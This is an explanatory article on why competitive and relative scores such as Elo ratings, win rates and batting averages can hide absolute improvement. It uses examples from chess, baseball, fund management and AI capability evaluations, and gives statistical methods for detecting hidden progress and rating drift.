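# Why absolute capability gains can disappear in competitive and adversarial evaluations, and how to recover them

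## What a score against opponents measures

Evaluators often measure the ability of chess players, computer programs or forecasters by having them compete and counting the results. This method is cheap, needs no answer key, and compares the competitors well. However, it does not measure their absolute level of performance, so they can all improve a lot without changing the results.

In January, two chess programs, A and B, play 100 games against each other and score 50 points each, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Their developers keep working on both. In December, the new A plays 100 games against the January A and scores 91, and the new B does equally well against the January B. When the two new programs play each other over 100 games, they again score 50 points each. Someone who saw only the matches between A and B would find no change.

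The 50 points are a relative score, a result that depends on who the opponents or fellow competitors were. Win rates and ranks are also relative scores. The opponent pool is the set of players, attackers, defenders or forecasters against whom an evaluator computes such a score. In this example, A's pool is just B. An absolute measure is a result on a standard that does not change when competitors improve, such as the number of steps a program completes on an unchanged task. The 91 points also came from games, but they show the gain because the opponent had stopped changing.

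Some games allow an absolute measure of skill. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Simple binary arithmetic identifies every winning move. With heaps of one, three and five counters, for example, the only winning move is to take three from the heap of five. An evaluator can therefore count how often a program finds a winning move, regardless of its opponent. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) used Nim to judge programs that learn by playing themselves, and measured more than their win rates. On larger boards, the part of the program that evaluates positions did no better than guessing. Win rates between two such programs would not reveal this weakness, because the programs would still share the wins.

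Most tasks have no such arithmetic, so an absolute measure takes more care. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) uses both kinds of measure in competitive programming. The rating on Codeforces, an online contest site, measures a contestant's standing in the pool and does not change when everyone improves by the same amount. For the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, Yao used the number of problems each team solved, which reflects the team's own work on a fixed set. This count is absolute only while the problems stay the same, but the organisers write a new set every year, and some sets are harder than others. Yao's analysis therefore removes the average difference between years, which also removes any gain that all of a year's teams share.

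### The Elo scale has no natural zero

The best-known relative score is the Elo rating. The physicist Arpad Elo developed it in 1959, and according to *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) it now also serves Go, football, Scrabble and several video games. The system gives each player a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the score between the two players. If A has the rating R_A and B has the rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

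E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one, so each December program in the example stands about 400 points above its January version.

The Elo formula is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, which *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) describes as the proper statistical formulation of Elo's predictions. The model gives each player a positive strength w, and the probability that A beats B is w_A / (w_A + w_B). Substituting w = 10^(R/400) for each player and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by w_A gives the Elo formula.

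If every player in the pool gains 200 points, the exponent becomes ((R_B + 200) − (R_A + 200))/400, the two 200s cancel, and E_A does not change. The extra points multiply every strength w by the square root of ten, about 3.16, and this factor cancels out of the fraction. For example, a player rated 2400 has the same expected score against one rated 2200 as a player rated 1800 has against one rated 1600 (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*).

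The reverse also holds. Suppose two lists of ratings predict the same expected score for every pair that plays. Because E_A always rises with R_A − R_B, the lists must agree on the rating gap in each pair. If a chain of such pairs links every player to every other, the lists agree on all the gaps, so one list is the other plus a constant. Game results therefore determine the differences between ratings but not the overall level of the pool, and extra games only make the measured differences more precise.

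Ratings can't measure the gap between two groups of players if no chain of games connects them. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, note that estimation becomes impossible if one group never plays the rest. The course notes *CSE702 Week 3* describe a practical case in which a group of chess players are all rated 200 points too low compared with the rest of the world. Their ratings still work well as long as the group stays isolated.

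Separate tournaments have the same problem, so evaluators have to set the overall level of the ratings by convention. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI models by playing the artifacts they build against one another, sets the mean rating at 1000 in every fit. A later tournament among much better models, fitted in the same way, would also average 1000. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes grading answers by pairwise comparison, with separate Elo ratings for each version of the task. Rating levels are not comparable across versions, so the plan is to standardise each set of ratings on a control group that did the same version.

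The rule for updating ratings also keeps the average constant. After each game, A's rating becomes R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is the actual score, E_A is the expected score and K sets the size of the step. B's rating follows the same rule. The players' scores add up to one point, as do their expected scores, so the two rating changes add up to K(1 − 1) = 0. With K = 32, a player at 1600 who beats one at 1800 gains 24.3 points and the loser drops 24.3, so their average stays at 1700. In a closed pool where everyone has the same K, the total never changes.

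When the ratings must add up to a fixed total, a program's rating can fall even though the program has improved. Suppose four programs are all rated 1500. One improves by 100 points and the other three by 200, each measured against its own old version. After enough games, the first program should be rated 100 points below the others. Since the four ratings must still add up to 6000, the others settle around 1525 and the first around 1425, which is 75 points lower than where it started.

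Human chess players may also have improved without their ratings rising. Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied 3.9 million tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. In September 2020 the free chess engine Stockfish 12 added a neural network for evaluating positions, and anyone with a laptop could prepare with it. Draws made up about 24 percent of games before the Covid interruption and about 28 percent after it, while the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. Stronger players draw more often, so the extra draws suggest that the same rating now reflects better play. Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimate that players rated 2000 after the change drew as often as players rated 2144 before it. Ratings hardly moved because draws that replace equal numbers of wins and losses don't change the expected score.

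Draws rose about as much when the same two players met again with the same colours, so a change in who was playing is unlikely to explain the rise. Better play is still only an inference from the results. The data contain no moves and no record of who used an engine, and something else could have made draws more common. In Go, where draws almost never happen, a gain shared by both players could fail to show up in the results at all.

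### The Red Queen effect

The older name for this pattern, the Red Queen, comes from biology. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law", a study of how long groups of species last in the fossil record. Within a group, the chance of extinction stayed roughly constant however long its members had already existed. Van Valen proposed that species keep adapting but don't become safer, because their predators, prey and competitors adapt too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do" to stay in one place. Paleontologists have since disputed how widely the constant rate holds, but the name spread, and in 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller used it for computer simulations in which populations evolve against each other.

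In an evaluation, the Red Queen effect occurs when all competitors improve but their scores against each other stay the same. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up this kind of race in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs share one computer memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote and altered the programs, and in each round it had to produce a new one that could defeat those from earlier rounds.

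Under Kumar and colleagues' scoring rule, the N programs in a battle share N units of fitness in total, divided at each moment among those still running. The average score is therefore always one unit per program, however well the programs play. To find out whether the programs were improving, the researchers also ran them against 317 human-written programs that did not change. Across 96 runs, the average share of these that an evolved program could beat or tie rose over the rounds.

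However, a flat score does not prove hidden progress. Competitors may be standing still, or they may be beating one another in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kumar and colleagues found 77 percent fewer cycles when each new program competed against up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest. Cycles also undermine the Elo formula, which represents each player's skill by a single number. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which Elo ratings carry no information. The problem also arises in chess. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of matches among about 200 chess programs in which the Bradley-Terry model fitted poorly.

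Other evaluations have the same structure as these games. In self-play, a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents grow stronger as it does. In an attack-versus-defence security test, attackers try to break into a system or make it misbehave while defenders try to stop them, and the attackers' success rate depends on both sides. Forecasters in a tournament do not act on each other, but their ranks still depend on how well the others do, as do peer scores, which compare each forecaster with the others on the same questions. If every forecaster's error halves, the ranking can stay the same.

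### Why a threshold needs a scale that stays put

This is a problem when somebody has to act on the level of ability itself, though not much of one for a sports league, which only needs to know who is best. One example is dangerous-capability tracking, the repeated testing of AI systems for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

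Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once its model succeeds in half of its attacks on a defended test network. In the first year, 30 attacks in 100 succeed. In the second year the model is far more capable, but the defenders have better tools too, and again 30 attacks in 100 succeed, so the developer adds no safeguards. Against the first year's network, the new model might have succeeded 80 times in 100, and many real organisations will still be running defences of that age. The developer could also make the opposite mistake, because if a weaker team takes over the defence, the success rate may pass 50 percent with no change in the model.

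The relative score measures whether current defences hold against current attackers. Which comparison a threshold should use depends partly on marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond a chosen baseline. Whichever comparison the developer chooses, the threshold must mean the same thing when the system is tested as it did when the developer chose it, so the scale needs a fixed point outside the pool of opponents. Jones used perfect play as that point in the board game Hex. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine cells, so Jones set perfect play at zero and placed every other program below it. A rating of −50 therefore means nearly perfect play in any year.

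### Three ways for a gain to go missing

The two chess programs at the start improved by the same amount, so their gains cancelled and the score stayed at 50–50. That score correctly measured the gap between them, which was still zero, so refining the arithmetic won't reveal the gain. To measure the gain, the evaluator needs something from outside the pool, such as an old version or an unchanged task.

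The spread between competitors can also shrink. A program that leads its rival by 200 points scores about 76%. If both improve but the rival improves faster and cuts the lead to 50 points, the program's score falls to 57%. Luck then accounts for more of the difference between their results. Real data can show both a common gain and a shrinking spread. Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimate that the improvement was worth about 206 points to players rated 1700 and 144 to players rated 2000, and that a 100-point lead after the change corresponded to only 79 points before it.

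A rating scale can drift over time. Under inflation, a given rating represents less skill than it used to, and under deflation it represents more. One source of deflation is equal improvement by everyone in a pool with a fixed average rating, since 1500 then represents better play. But a scale can also drift when nobody's play has changed, for instance because players retire with more points than they had when they joined. The difference between ratings from two different years may therefore mismeasure the change in skill, even if each rating is correct within its own pool.

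## Deciding whether a flat result can hide progress: the paradox of skill

When scores stay flat, their spread can help show whether competitors have improved together or stood still, because competitors often become more alike as they improve. Baseball has one of the longest records of this pattern, and people have debated it for decades, so the main objections are well known.

### Why nobody has hit .400 since 1941

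A batting average is a player's hits divided by at-bats, the official attempts to hit. In 1941 Ted Williams of the Boston Red Sox averaged .406, and no major-league player has reached .400 over a full season since. *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball* (Miceli, 2005) lists 35 seasons of .400 or higher, 22 of them before 1901.

The league batting average was .259 from 1876 to 1890, when twelve players hit .400, and .259 again in the 1980s, when nobody did. If .400 hitting had disappeared because hitters got worse, or because pitchers and fielders improved faster than hitters, the league average should have fallen. Its stability is partly deliberate. After averages sank in the 1960s, the leagues lowered the pitcher's mound and shrank the strike zone in 1969, and averages recovered. Because a batting average is a relative score, a steady league average means only that hitters have kept pace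 with pitchers and fielders.

Stephen Jay Gould, a paleontologist at Harvard, measured the spread of batting averages instead. For each season from 1876 to 1980, he calculated the standard deviation of the regular players' averages, roughly the typical distance between one player's average and the league's. It started above .050, last exceeded .040 in 1911, and stayed between about .029 and .034 from 1942 onwards. The five best and five worst hitters both moved towards the league average. Dan Fox extended the calculation to 2006 in Baseball Prospectus' *The Myth of the Golden Age* and found that the spread kept falling as a percentage of the league average. An average of .400 was 2.7 standard deviations above the average for regular players in the 1920s and 3.98 above it in the 1990s. On a bell curve, about one player in 290 would exceed .400 in the 1920s and one in 29,000 in the 1990s.

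Gould took the shrinking spread as a sign of better play. In the 1890s fielders didn't yet know where to stand, so a great hitter like Willie Keeler could aim for the gaps. Once some teams worked out good positions, the others copied them. Teams also stopped hiring men who fielded well but couldn't hit. The best hitters of 1900 may already have been close to the limit of the human body, which left the average player with far more room to improve.

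Gould had a nearly absolute measure in fielding average, the share of chances that a player handles without an error. A ground ball doesn't get much harder to field when the other team improves. The league's fielding average rose from .887 in the 1870s to .969 in the 1920s and .977 in the 1970s, so errors fell from about 11 per 100 chances to about 2. Gould acknowledged that better gloves and smoother fields explain some of this. The figures still support a general rise in the quality of play, though they don't measure how much hitters improved.

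### How luck's share grows

The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin turned Gould's explanation into a general claim, the paradox of skill. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he credited Gould with the idea and said that where both skill and luck affect results, luck becomes more important as skill improves. The claim holds only if skill becomes more uniform as it rises and the contribution of luck stays about the same, conditions Mauboussin gave in another interview, quoted in *Skill-Luck Continuum* (2012).

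Hedge Fund Alpha's *Michael Mauboussin on The Paradox of Skill* (2013) reprints a simple model of the paradox. Each player's result is the sum of one number drawn from a jar of skill and one drawn from a jar of luck. If the skill numbers all rise and move closer together, the players are better, but luck accounts for more of the difference between their results. *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which two excellent tennis players of identical skill produce results that look random.

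The same model gives an equation, which also appears in FutureBlind's *How to separate luck and skill*:

Var(results) = Var(skill) + Var(luck)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The equation assumes that skill and luck are independent, so better players are no luckier than worse ones. If they aren't independent, the right-hand side needs a third term, 2Cov(skill, luck), where Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two vary together. Some tournaments break the assumption by pairing leaders with leaders. Stronger players then face harder opponents, which makes the covariance negative, and the results make the players look more alike than they are.

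For a batting average, the evaluator can calculate the luck term. Suppose a hitter has a true chance of .270 at every at-bat and bats 500 times. The standard deviation from luck alone is

√(0.270 × 0.730 / 500) = 0.0199

or about .020. Now suppose the observed standard deviation across the league is .040. The variance of the results is 0.0016, luck accounts for 0.0004 of it, and the remaining 0.0012 is skill, or about 75 percent. If the observed standard deviation falls to .027, the total variance is 0.00073. Luck still accounts for about 0.0004, so skill's share drops to about 46 percent. The standard deviation of skill has fallen from about .035 to .018, nearly half, while the observed spread has fallen by only a third.

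Luck is no larger in the second league than in the first. Its share grew because the differences in skill shrank, and the calculation would come out the same whether the hitters had improved or declined. If players keep the same skill for two seasons and their luck is independent between seasons, the correlation between the two seasons' averages equals skill's share, which is 0.75 in the first league and 0.46 in the second. An evaluator who can't calculate luck from a formula can therefore estimate its share by running the same contest twice.

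Short seasons can distort the estimate, because luck causes more variation in results when there are fewer attempts. National League teams played at most 70 games in 1876, so a regular with 300 at-bats would have had a luck standard deviation of about .026. Longer seasons therefore explain a small part of the early fall in Gould's figures. The formula also counts everything except coin-flip luck as skill, so a player whose home park favours hitters will look more skilled, as will a program that happened to meet weak opponents.

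### Evidence from runners and fund managers

In running, finishing times measure improvement directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from the spread. Advisor Perspectives' review of Mauboussin's book *The Success Equation* reports that the winning time in the men's Olympic marathon fell by about 25 minutes between 1932 and 2008, while the gap between the winner and the runner in 20th place fell from 40 minutes to 9. The gaps alone would show that the runners had become more alike, but not that they had become faster.

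The 25-minute drop in the winning time is better evidence of improvement than the shrinking gap between the winner and the 20th finisher, because the gap also depends on how many people run. About 30 runners started the race in 1932 and about 95 in 2008. In a larger field, the 20th finisher will usually be closer to the winner even if the runners are no better on average. An evaluator who compares the top 20 entrants from two years has the same problem whenever the number of entrants has changed.

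Professional investing has no absolute measure of skill like a race time, because every investor competes to buy the same underpriced shares. In *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015) studied 3,126 American funds whose managers pick stocks, from 1979 to 2011. They compared each fund's return, before fees, with that of a benchmark, a standard basket of similar shares. On average, the funds did no better against their benchmarks at the end of the period than at the start.

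Meanwhile, the industry's size, which Pástor and colleagues measured as the share of the stock market that these funds owned, rose by 14.4 percentage points. Allowing for differences in skill between funds, they estimated that each extra point lowered a fund's return by 0.0326 percent a month, so the whole rise lowered it by about 0.47 percent a month. They defined a fund's skill as the return it would have earned above its benchmark on its first dollar, with no other funds competing. By this definition, the average fund's skill rose from 0.24 percent a month in 1979 to 0.42 percent in 2011.

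Their method gives each fund one fixed level of skill, so the rise must come from changes in which funds were operating, mainly the arrival of better ones. Funds up to three years old beat funds more than ten years old by 0.9 percent a year. A typical fund's results also got worse with age. It earned 37 basis points a month more in its first year than after its twentieth, and that advantage was gone by year 12. When Pástor and colleagues controlled for the size of the industry, the decline with age disappeared. This fits a fund whose skill stays about the same while stronger rivals arrive.

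The skill estimate is much less direct than a stopwatch time. It extrapolates from the industry's actual range of sizes to a fund with no competitors, which nobody has observed. If industry size is a proxy for something else that changed over those years, the estimate will be wrong. Pástor and colleagues tested one version of this problem by adding a time trend, and the effect of industry size became larger in their main sample. *Alpha and the Paradox of Skill* reports another calculation that seems to contradict theirs. In that calculation, the share of skilled managers rose from about 10 percent to about 20 percent in 1993 and then fell to 1.6 percent in 2011. If managers count as skilled only when they beat a benchmark, that share is a relative score and could fall while every manager improved.

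The fund data are also an exception to the usual pattern, because the spread of skill widened as skill rose. Estimated skill at the 90th percentile rose from 98 to 123 basis points a month, while at the 10th percentile it hardly moved. Checking only for a shrinking spread would have missed the gain.

### Why the spread is only a clue

A narrower spread does not prove that average ability has risen. Suppose the players in a league have abilities spread evenly between 40 and 100, with an average of 70, and each player's batting average is .270 times the player's ability divided by the league's average ability. The best player hits .386. If the league replaces its weakest players, so that abilities run from 60 to 100, average ability rises to 80 and the best player hits .338. If the league instead loses its strongest players, so that abilities run from 40 to 80, average ability falls to 60 and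 the best remaining player hits .360. In both cases the spread narrows, the top batting average falls and the league's batting average stays at .270, even though average ability rose in the first case and fell in the second.

The first case is essentially Miceli's model, in which the best players never improve and better scouting only removes the weakest. Average ability rises even though no player has got better. The same thing happens when developers stop entering their weaker programs in a tournament, which matters to an evaluator who wants to know about the strongest systems.

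Newcomers can also widen the spread while everybody improves. In Miceli's baseball examples, adding teams to the league lowers the bottom of the range, because the league has to hire players who would not have made it before, and performance-enhancing drugs raise the top. In a contest between programs, one new entrant far ahead of the rest would also raise the top, even if every older program had improved.

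Nelson (2020), an investment analyst, criticizes the paradox of skill in *The Success Equation Book Review*, arguing that baseball and investing have simply changed. Hitters now swing for home runs and accept a lower batting average, which could explain why no one hits .400 anymore. The spread in results can also be narrow when skill is low, as in Nelson's example of a league of small children, none of whom can hit a home run. In basketball, by Mauboussin's own account, results became more varied as skill improved.

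Nelson's point about home runs can be tested with statistics that account for power. Slugging percentage counts a home run as four times a single, and OPS adds slugging to the rate at which a player reaches base. Baseball Prospectus found that the spread of both had narrowed over the previous three decades, along with the spread of batting averages. If hitters had merely swapped singles for home runs, there would be no obvious reason for the spread of slugging to shrink too. The narrowing therefore looks real, but it can't rule out the league of small children. Ruling that out takes evidence other than the spread, such as the fielding averages or recorded times in other sports.

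Nelson has a stronger case on investing. The average share of a fund's holdings that differs from its benchmark fell from 75 percent in 1980 to about 60 percent in 2010, according to figures Nelson takes from Mauboussin's book. Funds that stay closer to their benchmarks make more similar bets, so they will get more similar results whatever their skill. Mauboussin and Callahan also report that the gap between the best and worst funds shrinks when stocks move more alike, because managers then have less room to choose well or badly. A shrinking spread of fund returns is therefore weak evidence of rising skill. The estimates by Pástor and colleagues don't depend on that spread.

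Some analysts try to correct for the changing spread by counting standard deviations from the average. Williams was four standard deviations above average in 1941, and Mauboussin calculated that a hitter equally far above average in 2011 would have hit .380. This helps explain why .400 averages disappeared, but it treats the two hitters as equals, which is right only if the two leagues were equally good. *Comparing baseball players across eras via the novel Full House Model* (2022) criticises earlier methods for ignoring changes in the talent pool and so ranking too many players from before baseball's racial integration among the best ever. Its own model also accounts for the size and quality of the talent pool at the time. According to the University of Illinois (2025), the model places Barry Bonds and Willie Mays above Hank Aaron and Babe Ruth. That ranking depends on an assumption about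 how much talent a larger pool contains, so it isn't independent proof that play improved.

### A procedure for checking a flat result

Suppose 21 programs play a tournament every year, and each plays 400 games, 20 against every other program. Every game has a winner and a loser, so the average win rate is 50 percent every year. The standard deviation of the win rates is 6 percentage points in the first year and 3.5 in the second.

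The evaluator first estimates how much win rates vary by luck. For a program that wins about half of its 400 games, the standard deviation of the win rate due to luck is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The evaluator could check this figure by rerunning the tournament with the same programs and settings.

Next, subtracting the variances gives a skill standard deviation of √(6² − 2.5²) = 5.5 points in the first year and √(3.5² − 2.5²) = 2.4 points in the second. Skill's share of the variance has fallen from 83 percent to 49 percent. With 21 programs, each observed standard deviation is uncertain by about 16 percent, so the fall is probably real. With five programs, the uncertainty would be about 35 percent, and a fall of this size would be weak evidence of a real change. The evaluator should also check whether the rules, the number of games or the list of entrants has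 changed, since any of these can narrow the spread.

The third and most informative check is whether an unchanged competitor is losing rank. Suppose the same version of a program entered both years and won 55 percent of its games in the first year and 46 percent in the second. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall of 9 points is unlikely to be chance. On the Elo scale, the program went from about 35 points above the average opponent to about 28 below, so the rest of the pool gained roughly 60 points on it, give or take 50. If the program had stayed at 55 percent, the narrower spread would have been no reason to believe in hidden progress. Its win rate could also fall because weak programs dropped out, so the evaluator can repeat the comparison using only opponents whose developers entered both years.

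People are harder to hold constant than programs. Baseball Prospectus describes a method that compares players who stay in the league from one season to the next, and gives two objections to it. Players get worse as they age, and teams tend to keep those who have just had a lucky season, so the players' results would fall even if the league's standard of play didn't change. Berry, Reese and Larkey (1999) estimated the effect of ageing separately when they used overlapping careers to compare players across eras in baseball, hockey and golf. A program doesn't age, but it can still be chosen because of a lucky result. If the evaluator chooses last year's winner as the unchanged competitor because it won 60 percent of its games, its expected win rate in a repeat of the same tournament is only about 58 percent, since 17 percent of the variance in win rates was due to luck. The evaluator should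 therefore choose the program before seeing the results.

A group that nobody selects for the skill in question can serve as a rough substitute. Baseball teams choose pitchers for their pitching, so there is little reason to expect their hitting to have improved as fast as other players'. Fox found that pitchers' hitting had declined steadily relative to other players' since 1871, except for a rise during the Second World War, when many regular players were in the armed forces. Pitchers may also practise hitting less than they used to, which would exaggerate the trend. The forecasting site Metaculus enters its own bots in its tournaments, and their fall in rank is a similar clue.

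Last, the evaluator works out how many games it takes to detect a small edge. Mauboussin and Callahan use roulette as an example, where a casino keeps an average of 2.7 percent of each bet. The ratio of this edge to the noise grows with the square root of the number of bets, from about 0.027 after one bet to about 27 after a million.

For a match between two programs, the standard error of the score after n games is about 0.5/√n. To tell 51 percent from 50, the evaluator needs two standard errors to equal 0.01:

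2 × 0.5/√n = 0.01, so √n = 100 and n = 10,000

At that length, a program whose true score is 51 percent has about an even chance of passing the test, because its measured score will fall below 51 percent half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about twice as many games.

| True score | Lead in Elo points | Games for the edge to equal two standard errors | Games for an 80 percent chance of detecting it |
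|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 52% | 14 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 55% | 35 | 400 | 800 |
| 60% | 70 | 100 | 200 |

Draws, which also occur in security contests, reduce the noise. If half the games are drawn, 5,000 games are enough to put a score of 51 percent two standard errors above 50 percent. But if the games repeat the same few openings, or one fault decides many of them, they are not independent and the evaluator needs more games. A 50–50 result over 100 games with no draws is compatible with a true score from about 40 to 60 percent, so either program could be about 70 Elo points stronger.

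## Checking whether a rating scale has drifted

An unchanged program's rating can show how far the field around it has moved. A list of human ratings covering fifty years has no such fixed reference, because human players change. To find out whether a rating of 2600 meant the same in 1976 as in 2009, an auditor has to trace how points entered and left the pool, and then compare the quality of play in those years.

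### How points enter and leave a pool

The total number of points in a pool follows a simple account:

change in total = points entrants bring − points leavers take + points the rules create

When every player has the same K, games only move points from one player to another, so the last term is zero. The scale can still drift because of the first two terms.

Suppose ten club players, all rated 1600, play at a steady level for years. A newcomer joins with a correct rating of 1400 and then improves until all eleven are equally strong. At these ratings, the formula gives the newcomer an expected score of 0.24 against a club player, but the newcomer now averages 0.50. With K = 20, the newcomer gains an average of 20 × 0.26 = 5.2 points in the next game, and the opponent loses the same amount. Points keep moving to the newcomer until all eleven ratings reach (10 × 1600 + 1400)/11 = 1582. Each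 club player has then lost 18 points without playing any worse.

If the newcomer then retires, the 182 points gained leave the pool for good. A second newcomer with the same career brings the club players down to 1565, and after ten such newcomers they are rated 1477. That rating now represents the skill that 1600 used to, so the scale has deflated by 123 points. A newcomer who enters at 1400 but already plays like a 1600 has the same effect without improving.

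The same mechanism can also inflate the scale. A newcomer who enters at 1800 but plays like a 1600 loses points to the club players, whose ratings rise to 1618. Ageing players who lose points before they retire also inflate the scale, because those points stay with the remaining players.

Unequal values of K can create points. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) gives most juniors and newcomers K = 40 and most adults K = 20. With K = 40, the newcomer in the example gains 10.4 points from that first game while the opponent still loses 5.2, and the eleven players settle at about 1590 instead of 1582. This only helps when the two players' K values differ. If two improving juniors draw with each other, both have K = 40 and no points enter the pool, although both have become stronger. Chess Scotland therefore adds points to a junior's rating before it calculates the opponent's expected score,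 so two equally rated juniors who draw both gain. The method follows Arpad Elo's principle that improving players deserve extra points, but players who stay the same shouldn't have to supply them (quoted in Batty, 2026, *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches*).

A rating floor, the lowest rating a player can have, can shift the scale in two ways. If the rules hold a losing player at the floor while the winner still gains, each such game adds points to the pool. The floor also determines who enters the pool. When players must perform above 2200 in their first games to get a rating, luck helps some qualify and keeps others out, so entrants are overrated on average. A low floor lets in many weak and fast-improving players, who tend to be underrated.

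Limits on rating differences can also cause drift. FIDE has long treated a gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400, which caps the favourite's expected score at 0.92. In October 2025 it dropped this cap for players above 2650. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) gives an example from Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE. A top grandmaster who scores a typical 12.5 points in 13 games against opponents below 2000 used to gain 5 rating points and now loses 5. The weaker player's calculation still uses the cap, so in the most lopsided games the two expected scores add up to 1.08 instead of 1. If both players have K = 10, each such game removes 0.8 points from the pool.

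Ratings in groups that rarely play each other can drift relative to one another even when the average of the whole pool stays the same. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) describes an extreme case from 1997, when Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner who had organised many events among a small group of low-rated inmates, reached second place on the United States rating list with 2789. Someone who looked at the games estimated Bloodgood's real strength at 2300 at most.

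National pools show a milder form of the same problem. *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, by Ghita, reports that more than 80 percent of FIDE-rated games in 2025 were between players from the same federation. Ghita used nearly 200,000 cross-border games from that year to estimate how far each federation's ratings were off, giving more weight to evenly matched games and repeating the calculation until the estimates settled. Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings and Swiss players 64 points below theirs. Players who face underrated opponents from abroad tend to lose rating points. For example, a Spanish player rated 1900 who draws with an equally strong Indian junior rated 1500 loses 20 × (0.92 − 0.50) = 8.4 points.

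### Judging the moves instead of the results

Chess players long worried about inflation, because high ratings had become common. Sonas (2009), in *Rating inflation*, counted 33 players rated above 2700 in 2009, up from 6 players 15 years earlier and 1 player 30 years earlier. Either the best players had improved or a 2700 rating now represented less skill. In *Report about K factor*, Sonas described significant inflation since 1985, especially up to 1997, and rejected the explanation that players had generally become more skilled. Kaloumenos (2010), in *Impressions from FIDE rating conference 2010*, reported that the grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja took the opposing side at the conference.

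Game results could not show whether the scale had drifted, because they only determine differences between players in the same pool. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, therefore judged players by their moves. They used the chess program Rybka 3 to search each position 13 half-moves deep and value up to 50 possible moves in pawns. A player who often chooses moves valued well below the best one is weak, regardless of the opponent.

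The values need scaling first. In more than 150,000 high-level games, players made larger errors when either side was well ahead, presumably because a fraction of a pawn matters less then. Regan and Haworth therefore shrank each difference more when the advantage on the board was larger. A move that turns a level position into a deficit of 0.35 pawns gets a scaled error δ of ln(1.35) = 0.30. The same 0.35-pawn loss by a player three pawns ahead gets ln(4/3.65) = 0.09.

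Their model then predicts how often a player of a given skill will choose each move. If the best move has probability p₀, a move with scaled error δ has probability

p = p₀^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

and the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. The parameter s is the player's sensitivity. A small s means that the player notices small differences between moves. The parameter c is consistency, and a high c means that the player rarely makes a serious mistake.

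In a level position with only two moves, one 0.35 pawns worse than the other, Regan and Haworth's model predicts that players rated 2700 choose the better move 80 percent of the time and players rated 1600 choose it 71 percent of the time. For the 2700 players, their estimates were s = 0.080 and c = 0.513, which give y = 0.139, and the 80 percent comes from solving p₀ + p₀^(1/0.139) = 1 for p₀, the probability of the better move. For the 1600 players, the estimates were s = 0.168 and c = 0.436. A single move is weak evidence of a player's rating, but the difference is easy to detect over thousands of moves.

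Regan and Haworth connected these parameters to Elo ratings using games in which both players were rated close to the same round number, such as 2500 or 2600. They collected more than 6,000 games from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009, and each group contained about 5,000 to 25,000 moves. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions and positions where one side led by more than three pawns. For each group, they chose the s and c that best reproduced how often the players picked the best move, the second-best and so on. Because c rose almost linearly with rating, they fixed it to the values on that line and estimated s again.

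In 2006–2009, players rated 2700 played the program's top-ranked move 56 percent of the time, and players rated 1600 did so 43 percent. At a given rating, s was nearly the same in all three periods. For players rated 2500, for example, it was 0.091, 0.092 and 0.093. Regan and Haworth concluded that ratings had inflated little or not at all, and had possibly deflated somewhat.

A follow-up with Macieja converted these parameters into an Intrinsic Performance Rating, or IPR, which puts the quality of a set of moves on the Elo scale. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, first calculated the average error e that a player with a given s and c would make on one shared set of positions. A straight line fitted to the 2006–2009 games then gave

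IPR = 3571 − 15,413 × e

For example, an expected error of 0.0624 pawns per move gives an IPR of 2609. If Elo ratings had inflated, players from the 1970s would have higher IPRs than players with the same Elo rating in the 2000s.

| Elo rating | IPR, 1976–1979 | IPR, 1991–1994 | IPR, 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | too few games | 2659 | 2698 |
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
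| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |
| 2200 | too few games | 2173 | 2192 |

Between the first and last periods, IPR fell by about 20 points at ratings of 2600 and 2500, and rose by 29 at 2400 and 47 at 2300. On average, it rose 9 points in thirty years. Regan and colleagues trusted only the first three digits of each figure, and the 2011 paper gave no confidence intervals, so the data can't exclude a drift of a few tens of points, but they make it hard to believe that a 2600 rating had lost 100 points of its value.

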